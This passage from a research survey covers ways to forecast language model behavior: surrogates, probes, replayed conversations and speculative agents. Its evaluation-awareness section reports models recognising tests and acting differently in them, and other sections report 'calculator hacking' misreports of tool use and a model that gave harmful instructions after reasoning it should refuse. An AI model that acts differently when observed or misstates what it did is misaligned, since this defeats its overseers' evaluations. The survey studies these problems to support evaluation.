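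This saved between 15.0% and 28.0% of the labels, and 22.9% on average. With GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate for GPT-5.4, 22 graduate-level science questions gave the same precision as 30 random ones. In a separate test with Qwen models, the method cut the squared error to 83.7% of random sampling's. Knowing exactly how much the target's results varied within each group would have cut it only to 82.8%, so reducing it further would require better groups.

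A surrogate's predictions can also correct the estimate without biasing it. Suppose a surrogate predicts a 6% failure rate over the whole pool and 8% on the sample drawn from it. The sample is probably harder than the pool, so if the target failed on 9% of the sample, the corrected estimate is 9 − (8 − 6) = 7%. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with the weights above. With the best scaling, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and 0.5 leaves 75%. The paper tests the method on tabular data and images, and its value for language models depends on how high ρ is there.

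### When the surrogate makes the prompts

The weights in active testing work because the pool is fixed before the surrogate ranks it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the surrogate to define the pool instead. Its method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space, where each token has a position. The tokens nearest those points form a prompt. The target model answers it, and the researchers measure either the length of the response or how much it repeats itself.

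To reach rare behavior, RareTrap starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the most extreme responses. It makes small changes to the numbers behind those prompts to get 900 more that are at least as extreme, then repeats the process. Each time it keeps only the most extreme tenth, it multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. For OLMo 3 7B, the most extreme tenth of responses had at least 479 tokens in the first round and at least 992 in the second. In the third round, 38.5% reached the threshold of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.385%. This took 2,800 runs.

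Eshra and colleagues mostly built the prompts with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. They compared the results with those from prompts built with the target model itself or, for two recent targets, with Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Target | Behavior | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts from another model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 20,000 tokens or more | 0.93% | 54.5% (target itself) | 59 |
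| GPT-OSS-20B | 20,000 tokens or more | 1.82% | 30.5% (target itself) | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 20,000 tokens or more | 9.04% | 1.91% (target itself) | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20,000 tokens or more | 0.39% | 0.33% (target itself) | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Extreme repetition | 0.61% | 0.04% (target itself) | 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 20,000 tokens or more | 0.13% | 0.67% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20,000 tokens or more | 7.21% | 8.63% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 1.2 |
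| Qwen3.8-27B | Extreme repetition | 4.96% | 0.09% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 56 |

The estimates vary so much between surrogates because each surrogate has its own tokens and arrangement of them, so the same random numbers produce different prompts. Changing the surrogate changes the population whose rate the method measures, and no weighting can correct for that. Eshra and colleagues point out that the two length estimates for Qwen3-14B are nearly equal and that Qwen3-14B shares its vocabulary with Qwen3-0.6B. But its two repetition estimates differ 15-fold, so a shared vocabulary is not enough to make the estimates agree.

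RareTrap can still compare target models on one set of prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 20,000 tokens on 1.31% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort did so on 0.03%. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating these figures as rates in real use, where few people type such prompts.

### Extrapolating from a small test to deployment

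Someone with the target's weights can estimate rare outputs more directly. Angell and colleagues altered each target's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, then sampled from the altered copy. They weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, so a response that the copy is 2,000 times as likely to write gets a weight of 1/2,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

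Such estimates cover prompts that someone has already chosen, but a deployed model will receive many more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test set to a large deployment. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled response shows the behavior. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. They use the line to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

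On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has −log p = 10 (a probability of about 0.005%) and the worst in 1,000 has −log p = 8 (about 0.03%). The factor is 0.8, so the forecast −log p is 6.4 for the worst in 10,000 (about 0.17%) and 5.12 for the worst in 100,000 (about 0.6%). A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably not have produced the behavior.

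Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler curve fitted to all the prompts. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler curve.

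In most of these tests, the researchers saved compute by measuring the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, which takes a single pass through the network. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

All the forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in deployment. Attackers who change their approach after a refusal would violate this assumption.

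### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI runs the new model on conversations that users have already had, instead of using surrogates or invented prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about tools. The forecast is the share of replies that show each kind of misbehavior, and after release the researchers measure real traffic in the same way.

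In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Their median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have had a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were around ten times bigger. The worst for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

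The forecasts also indicate whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts were right about the direction 12 times, and OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts was right 7 times. Over all 27 comparable cases, the forecasts were right 20 times and the usual test 16 times.

A harder baseline is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, which costs nothing. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations beat this assumption on 11 of 20 categories and did not have a lower average error on the researchers' chosen measure. It won 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be. (The team had revised these forecasts after the release, though before looking at the results.)

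Much of the error came from the replay rather than from changes in what users asked. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real traffic. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect it arose mainly because they generated the replays with different software from that used for real traffic, a problem they have since fixed.

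The sample size limits how rare a behavior the method can measure, and OpenAI puts the limit at 1 in 200,000 messages. In 200,000 replays, a behavior with that rate appears once on average and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. At the 8.8 cents per run from the earlier cost example, those replays would cost $17,600 before grading. A 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in ten million messages would take about 30 million runs and cost $2.6 million. A model that answers a billion messages a day would show that behavior about 100 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterward, and a cheap model could choose those conversations.

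Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts from about 100,000 of its conversations were off by roughly a factor of three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected to agents, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

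### Labels from tests that the target recognizes

Real conversations are also better than invented prompts because they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behavior and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of these judgments.

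A model that can recognize a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one. But GPT-5.2 also mentioned in its reasoning, unprompted, that it was being evaluated. It did so in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model that monitored this reasoning also rated such thoughts as having much more influence on GPT-5.2's decisions in those tests than in real use.

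If a target behaves differently on tests, its recorded answers are bad labels. Suppose it complies with 1% of harmful requests when a prompt looks like a test and 10% otherwise. A surrogate trained on test records will predict 1%, and it will look accurate on held-out test prompts because they contain the same cues. The weights used in active testing don't fix this, because they correct for which prompts the researcher chose and not for how the target behaved on them.

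*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that this problem can arise even when a model isn't certain it is being tested, because any regular difference between test prompts and real ones can affect its behavior. If its behavior depends on such cues, no finite set of tests can determine what it will do elsewhere.

Some suspicion is harmless for forecasting. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If an odd task also occurs in real use, the model will be about as suspicious there, so the test still represents real use. To tell the two kinds of suspicion apart, the institute reran tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a test environment. Someone collecting labels for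 a surrogate could make the same comparison before training the surrogate on them.

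## How much a predictor gains from the model's reasoning or internal states

People who forecast from prompts or train clones assume that a target's recorded answers are enough to predict its next ones. Others think that a predictor also needs the target's reasoning or measurements of its internal activity. The most informative tests keep the target and the questions fixed and vary only the information given to the predictor.

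### Forecasting from one recorded run

Levy and colleagues trained Behavior Forecasters, models that take the record of one run of the target, including its reasoning, and predict what the target would do on other runs. One forecaster predicts *rerun consistency*, the chance that another run on the same prompt would give the same answer. Another predicts *counterfactual sensitivity*, how much less often the target would give that answer if one part of the prompt were removed.

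Labels for rerun consistency come from the ten runs per prompt described earlier. For counterfactual sensitivity, the researchers also removed one part of the prompt at a time and ran the target ten times on each shortened version. If the target gives its usual answer in a fraction c of the original runs and c′ of the runs without that part, the label is

(c − c′) / c,

with any negative value counted as zero. Suppose a target answers "true" to a logic puzzle in nine of ten runs, but only in three of ten when one fact is missing. The label for that fact is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or 0.67. The researchers kept only prompts on which one answer appeared in at least 70% of the original runs, since otherwise ordinary variation could hide the effect of a removal.

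Labeling a prompt with 20 removable parts takes 210 runs, the same number needed to measure those sensitivities directly on a new prompt. By the earlier break-even formula, the forecaster starts to save compute after about as many forecasts as it had labeled prompts, if training takes little compute. Levy and colleagues used 5,628 prompts for this task and 4,500 for rerun consistency.

Each forecaster starts as a copy of the target, with a small network on top that turns the copy's activity into numbers between 0 and 1. Levy and colleagues trained the copy and the small network together. The forecaster processes the whole record in a single forward pass because it writes no text.

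For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the same numbers from the same records, without any training on the target. On Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster achieved a rank correlation of 0.740 for rerun consistency, compared with 0.224 for GPT-5.4 and 0.267 for Opus. For counterfactual sensitivity, it achieved 0.653, compared with 0.417 and 0.522. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, the forecaster's lead was large for rerun consistency (0.571 against 0.305 and 0.308) but small for counterfactual sensitivity (0.731 against 0.672 and 0.690). The forecaster used less than 1/10,000 of the frontier models' estimated compute, not counting the run of the target that all three had to read.

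All three predictors saw the same reasoning, so the forecaster's lead reflects training on the target's behavior rather than access to its reasoning. OLMo gained no advantage from being the target. When it read its own runs and made the same forecasts without training, it scored at most 0.159 for rerun consistency and 0.226 for counterfactual sensitivity.

### What the reasoning adds

To find out what the forecaster relied on, Levy and colleagues retrained the OLMo version with less information or a different starting point.

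| Version of the forecaster | Rerun consistency | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reasoning and answer | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Prompt and answer, no reasoning | 0.316 | 0.714 |
| Prompt only | 0.348 | 0.567 |
| Random starting weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| Frozen copy of the target, only the extra network trained | 0.475 | 0.245 |

The reasoning helped the forecaster a great deal in predicting rerun consistency. Without it, the forecaster did no better with the answer than with the prompt alone, perhaps because an answer doesn't show how close the target came to giving a different one. Removing the reasoning made almost no difference for counterfactual sensitivity, although the paper's text says it substantially hurt performance on both tasks.

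The prompt-only version did worse at counterfactual sensitivity partly because language models read from left to right. While processing one part of the prompt, a model hasn't yet seen the later parts, the reasoning or the answer. The better versions make their forecasts while reading a second copy of the prompt, placed after the answer. Without that copy, even a forecaster given the reasoning and the answer scored only 0.578.

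The version with random starting weights knew no English before this training, yet it scored fairly well on both tasks, so some of the signal must be superficial. For example, the forecaster may have learned that answers are more stable in one dataset than in another, or that long reasoning goes with unstable answers.

Levy and colleagues conclude that a predictor must start from the target's weights to perform well, but they compared this only with starting from random weights. A different pretrained model might work nearly as well, which would matter to anyone who can't get the target's weights. They also trained each version only once, so small differences between versions mean little.

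### Transfer to new datasets

The prompts came from three datasets. FEVEROUS consists of claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia, RuleTaker of artificial logic puzzles, and TreeCut of math word problems. To test transfer, Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster on two of the datasets and tested it on the third. The last column below gives the scores from this test, and the other columns give the scores from the main experiment on OLMo.

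| Forecast and dataset | Trained on all three | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun consistency, FEVEROUS | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.607 | 0.242 |
| Rerun consistency, RuleTaker | 0.627 | 0.245 | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| Rerun consistency, TreeCut | 0.140 | 0.058 | −0.043 | 0.118 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity, FEVEROUS | 0.660 | 0.621 | 0.574 | 0.368 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity, RuleTaker | 0.668 | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.446 |
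| Counterfactual sensitivity, TreeCut | 0.840 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.650 |

On an unfamiliar dataset, the forecaster did worse than at least one of the frontier models in five of the six cases. Its large lead in rerun consistency also came mostly from the logic puzzles. On FEVEROUS, Opus did slightly better than the forecaster with no training.

About 600 more training steps with labels from the new dataset brought counterfactual sensitivity back to 0.641, 0.661 and 0.846. Rerun consistency recovered less evenly, to 0.539, 0.438 and 0.193. Smaller changes caused fewer problems. For example, a forecaster trained on the other kinds of FEVEROUS claims still beat both frontier models on claims about numbers.

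Both targets were small open models, and Levy and colleagues capped their runs at 8,000 tokens. They left TreeCut out of the Qwen test because its runs were too long for the computers available. The results may not carry over to frontier models, which can write much longer reasoning.

### Probes that read the prompt's activations

A Behavior Forecaster has to read the model's first run, so it doesn't save the computation for that run. A *probe* can save that computation too. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

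Researchers often read the activations at the last token of the prompt. As Kazei explains, only that position can draw on the whole prompt, and the final layer's activations there determine the scores for the first token of the answer. At that point the target has read the prompt but written nothing. Reading the prompt costs only 0.8 of the 8.8 cents in the earlier Fable 5.2 example, although only Anthropic could put a probe on that model.

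Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict the answer that Llama 3.1 8B would give after writing out an explanation. They used a probe's prediction only when its confidence was above a threshold, set as the lowest confidence at which the probe was right at least 90% of the time on separate examples. Otherwise, they let Llama write its answer as usual. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the probes were confident enough to replace Llama on an average of 37% of questions.

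Across 27 text-classification datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and lowered task accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but neither figure measures fidelity. Average task accuracy rose slightly, apparently because the probe tended to mispredict the target's answer on questions the target got wrong.

The method made confident predictions much more often for some kinds of behavior than for others. On a mix of malicious and harmless requests, the probes confidently predicted whether the target would refuse on over 83% of prompts and were right more than 90% of the time. But the target had instructions to refuse malicious requests, so a classifier that detected them from the text alone might have done as well. When predicting whether the target would follow a required JSON format, the probes made confident predictions on over 8% of prompts in two datasets and on none in a third.

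The probes were slightly less accurate on longer outputs, with a correlation of about −0.06. Their accuracy was close to chance when predicting whether the target's answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect information the target lacks. Probes did better on larger targets, up to the largest Llama tested, which has 70 billion parameters.

In Kazei's earlier test, a predictor that used the words of the prompt closed a third of the gap between the majority baseline and 100% accuracy, while one that used the model's activations closed 60% of it.

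Refusals can sometimes be predicted without a trained probe. When Llama 3 8B refuses, it usually begins with "I". *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, measured the average probability of each possible first token. On harmful requests "I" averaged 0.95, while on harmless ones the most likely token was "Here", at 0.26. The probability of "I" can therefore serve as a refusal score, and an outsider can get it from any API that shows token probabilities. These averages don't show how often the score correctly predicts the response to an individual request. A reasoning model's first token usually begins its reasoning, so it may be much less useful for predicting the final answer.

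### Probes during the reasoning

Activations at the end of the prompt can't show which line of reasoning a model will sample. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, 2026) ran four open models ten times on each prompt in six tests of behavior such as refusal and sycophancy. Depending on the model and test, 23% to 88% of prompts led to different behavior on different runs. In one example, a model's chance of complying was 70% after a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to" and 40% after one beginning "Alright, so I need to", though each figure comes from only ten continuations, so the difference could be due to chance.

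Kortukov and colleagues cut responses off after each sentence, generated ten continuations from each cutoff, and trained a linear probe to predict how often the continuations would show a given behavior. The probe picked the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time and did best on refusal. Some of these scores may not be far above what always guessing the most common outcome would achieve. For example, gpt-oss-20b complied only 15.7% of the time in the refusal test, so always guessing "refuses" would probably be right more than 80% of the time. Probes trained only on finished answers predicted future behavior much less accurately, so recognizing a refusal is a different task from predicting one.

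A probe on partial reasoning is worth the extra access it needs only if it predicts better than a reader of the same text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped the reasoning at many points and predicted the final answer in three ways: by using a probe that combined the activations up to that point, by making the target model answer immediately, and by showing the text to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

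On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the first two methods were accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before Gemini could name the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually, so the probe had little early information to find on hard questions. Gemini's low early scores on MMLU don't show that an outside model would have predicted badly, because Gemini was told to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet indicate an answer. Without that instruction, a strong model could often have guessed the target's answer by solving the question itself.

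When a probe finds an answer early, it may be detecting an option the model is about to mention rather than a decision, according to *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026). Just before such mentions, probes on two sets of problems recovered the upcoming option much more accurately than the final answer. On MMLU questions, the final answer was the stronger signal.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, had several predictors use a harmful request and the target's reasoning to predict whether the response would be safe. A linear probe used the target's activations, while the others read the text. The predictors are scored by F1, which combines precision P (the share of "safe" predictions that are correct) and recall R (the share of safe responses that the predictor finds) as 2PR/(P + R). The paper's baseline guesses "safe" at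 random and scores 27% in the first test. Always guessing "safe" scores higher, and its scores can be calculated from the published shares of safe responses.

| Target and test | Always guessing "safe" | Fine-tuned ModernBERT | GPT-4.1 nano | Harmfulness classifier | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 43% | 43.6% | 52.1% | 51.8% | 69.1% |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 39% | 31.9% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 71.1% |
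| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 50% | 65.0% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 73.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 37% | 26.3% | 43.8% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 41% | 43.6% | 37.7% | 52.2% | 58.0% |

The probe had the highest F1 in every row. It also beat the full GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students in a smaller test with 100 training examples and 60 test cases. Students who studied the training examples did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. The reasoning can also mislead a careful reader. In one case, the target wrote in its reasoning that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave the harmful instructions.

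The result is less clear for the two R1 targets, which are small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On a measure that doesn't depend on a cutoff between "safe" and "unsafe", a text classifier scored slightly higher than the probe on one target (53.2 against 52.7) and clearly higher on the other (61.1 against 54.2).

### Forecasting the answer's activations

Most probes predict one behavior each, so every new behavior requires a new probe. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) instead uses the activations from reading a prompt to predict the target's average activations over its whole answer. A forecaster can then apply any number of probes to this predicted average before the target writes its first token.

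The training data consisted of 500,000 prompts from real conversations, with four answers per prompt from Qwen3.5-9B. On new prompts of the same kind, the best network explained 88% of the variation in average answer activations, compared with 78% for a linear formula. On two unfamiliar datasets, it explained 76% and 72%. Much of this variation may reflect an answer's subject, language or format, which is of little use for forecasting a choice.

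In a more relevant test, He and Jiralerspong applied probes for behavior such as deception to the predicted activations. In all four groups of behavior, these forecasts beat classifiers that used the prompt's activations directly, though some gains were small. They had trained the network on 500,000 ordinary prompts without behavior labels, so the method may be most useful when labels are scarce.

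A version that predicts a range of possible answers can also forecast how much the answers will vary, again without running the model. On familiar kinds of prompt, its ranking of prompts by variability had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual ranking. On Google's Gemma 4 12B, the best correlation was only 0.37. The variability of activations also differs from the chance that the final answer changes, which Levy and colleagues forecast.

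He and Jiralerspong also tried reading the prompt with a different model. With 100,000 training prompts, activations from the older Qwen2.5-7B explained 81% of the variation in Qwen3.5-9B's answers, compared with 86% for Qwen3.5-9B's own activations. The figures for Gemma 4 were 82% and 85%. Another competent model can therefore supply most of what the target's own prompt activations reveal. Training still required the target's answer activations, so the method as tested doesn't work on a closed model.

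### What each kind of access costs

Someone with only an API can still question the target about its answer. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, asked about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and fed the probabilities of "yes" to a linear classifier. It often matched or beat classifiers that read the target's hidden states. But it predicted whether the answer was correct, not what the target would choose. (The target's explanation of its answer is another source of information for an outsider.)

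The method is also expensive for a frontier model. At Fable 5.2's list prices, 50 follow-ups to a 1,000-token question would cost 40 cents for input alone, while four complete reruns would cost 35 cents. Because Anthropic does not show token probabilities, the forecaster would have to estimate each probability by asking the same question repeatedly.

| What the predictor uses | Cost of one forecast, after training | Available to an outsider with only an API | Evidence on accuracy |
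|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | No run of the target | Yes | 82.0% in Kazei's test, with a baseline of 73.2% |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | The target reads the prompt | No | 89.4% on the same questions |
| Activations during the reasoning | Part of a run | No | F1 of 69.1% in Chan and colleagues' first test, against 52.1% for the best reader of the text |
| The record of one run | One run and one pass of the forecaster | Not as built, since it starts from the target's weights | Rank correlation of 0.568 for rerun consistency, against 0.348 from the prompt alone |
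| One run and follow-up questions | One run and about 50 short queries | Yes | Often as good as hidden states for predicting correctness |
| Ten runs | Ten runs | Yes | Measures the answer rates directly, with sampling error |

Access to the model's reasoning or internal states improves prediction by varying amounts, and it helps most where the outcome depends on what happens during a run. A record of a finished run comes too late for anyone who needs the forecast before the target model acts, but a probe on the prompt or on partial reasoning can provide one in time, for instance to prepare an agent's next tool call.

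Outsiders forecasting a closed model's behavior have to choose between using the prompt, asking follow-up questions and paying for more runs. If the provider shows the full reasoning, they could also train an open model as the forecaster, but Levy and colleagues did not test this.

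## How often smaller models guess an agent's next action

Most of the results so far concern one answer to one prompt. But an agent repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search or a customer database, reads the result and decides what to do next, often for dozens of steps. Each choice depends on everything before it, so a surrogate that predicts single answers well could still start to mispredict an agent's actions within a few steps.

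Engineers trying to make agents faster have most directly measured how often smaller models guess an agent's next action. Their systems guess the next step and start it while the agent is still thinking. A wrong guess wastes only some computing, so such a system can be useful even if it is usually wrong. The system has to compare every guess with the agent's actual choice, which shows how often the smaller model is right.

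### Agreement on single tokens

Engineers first used this idea for tokens. In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model writes the next few tokens of a reply, and the target checks them all in one pass, which is faster than having the target write them one at a time. If the target gives a drafted token probability p and the draft model gave it probability q, the software keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). When it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens the draft model gave too little probability. The finished text has exactly the same probability distribution as text the target writes alone.

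The draft model proposes a given token with probability q and the software keeps it with probability min(1, p/q), so the chance of both is min(p, q). Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate:

Σ min(p, q) = 1 − TV(p, q).

*TVP* (2026) credits this result to Leviathan and colleagues, among others. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Suppose the target model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The distance is 0.2, and the acceptance rate is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 80%.

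The acceptance rate measures how similar two models' probabilities are, not how often one model guesses the other's output. A perfect copy of this target would have a 100% acceptance rate, but a run of the copy would match a run of the target only 54% of the time, as calculated earlier. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes another rule under which the draft model always proposes its most likely token. The acceptance rate is then the target's probability for that token, which is 70% in the example. A forecaster who can make only one guess would want this second rate.

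Acceptance rates can be high even for small draft models. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) had models with 1.5 billion parameters draft for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 math problems. A draft model from the same family as the target had an acceptance rate of about 92%. The rate did not fall over the first 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Earlier work had found a decline, but with draft models trained on much shorter texts.

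Acceptance varied by type of token. For numbers and mathematical operators, it was at least 93% in every setup. For words such as "wait" and "however", it was 78.8% with the draft model from the same family and 44.4% with one from another family. These words often mark a point where the target model reconsiders its approach, so the draft models did worst where accuracy probably matters most to a forecaster.

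Meng also shows that acceptance can be high while the two models' top choices differ. If the target gives two tokens 51% and 49% and the draft model gives them 49% and 51%, the acceptance rate is 98%, but their most likely tokens differ. Such near-ties seem to matter less on average. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with the originals. The share of tokens on which the top choice changed was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. A draft model that is not an altered copy of its target might behave differently.

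The chance that a smaller model matches a whole output falls quickly as the output gets longer. *StarSD* (2026) explains that engineers often assume that every token has the same acceptance rate β and that acceptances are independent, so the chance of keeping the first j tokens is βʲ. If β is 92.2%, that chance is 44% for ten tokens, 1.7% for 50 and 0.03% for 100. The assumption works well over short stretches. It predicts that the software keeps an average of 3.94 tokens from each five-token draft, and Meng measured 3.97.

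In speculative decoding, the target model supplies the right token after every rejection, and the draft model continues from there. A surrogate running alone gets no corrections, so its text will soon differ from the target's even if the two models agree on more than 90% of tokens. Differently worded texts can still lead to the same action, so results for whole actions are more informative than token agreement.

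### The speculator and the actor

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, applied the idea to agents. They call the slow, authoritative system the *actor* and the fast model that makes the guesses the *speculator*. While the actor works on the current step, the speculator guesses the result, and the software starts the call that would follow from each guess. Once the actor finishes, the software compares the actor's result with the guesses. If a guess was correct, the next call is already running; otherwise, the software discards the early work and the agent continues as usual. Starting calls early is safe only for steps without lasting effects, such as searches, or for steps the software can undo.

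Ye and colleagues got their best result in chess. The speculator made three guesses at each move, and at least one was right 54.7% of the time, which shortened the games by 19.5%. In a typical position with about 30 legal moves, three random guesses would include the right move about 10% of the time. The speculator was the same model as the actor, GPT-5, rather than a smaller one, because they found that using the same model gave the most accurate guesses. The actor ran with high reasoning effort and the speculator with low.

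On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia searches, the speculator guessed what Wikipedia would return, and the actor chose its next call from the guessed text. With three guesses, up to 46% of next calls matched. This figure partly measures whether the actor makes the same choice with slightly wrong information. In a simulated online shop, speculators had to guess the customer's next message as well as the calls needed to answer it, and 22% to 38% of the calls were right.

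Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, had GPT-4.1 mini guess once at each action that GPT-5.4, a much stronger and more expensive model, had taken in recorded runs. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a memory that grew after each task. It held counts of which action tends to follow which, examples from similar past situations, and a list of the model's own repeated mistakes. The examples resemble Ho's stored questions, except that each describes a stage in a task.

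Memory raised accuracy from 12.7% to 19.9% on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, and from 20.5% to 27.5% on HotpotQA. In both tasks, the smaller model also had to guess the environment's reply, such as the customer's answer or the text of a Wikipedia page, before guessing the agent's response to it.

This extra guess can't be the only reason for the low scores. Accuracy was no higher on WebArena and VisualWebArena, two tests of agents that use websites, even though the speculator predicted only the action and the target was the weaker GPT-5 mini. One cause was that the agents refer to buttons and links by arbitrary numbers that change from page to page. The speculator hadn't seen the next page, so it could correctly predict a click on "Add to cart" and still get the number wrong.

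| Task | Target | Predictor | Guesses per step | Also had to guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Ye and colleagues | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, low effort | 3 | Nothing | 54.7% |
| HotpotQA, Ye and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Several fast models | 3 | Wikipedia's reply | Up to 46% |
| HotpotQA, Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | Wikipedia's reply | 20.5%, with memory 27.5% |
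| τ²-bench, Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | The customer's or database's reply | 12.7%, with memory 19.9% |
| WebArena, Li and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | Nothing | 19.8%, with memory 23.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Li and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | Nothing | 12.5%, with memory 17.4% |

When Li and colleagues ran three copies of the speculator with the same prompt on HotpotQA, accuracy rose by only 5.6 points, from 27.5% to about 33%. If the three guesses had been independent, at least one would have been right 62% of the time. The copies evidently made many of the same mistakes. In the chess test, one speculator listed three moves in order of confidence, which avoids repeated guesses.

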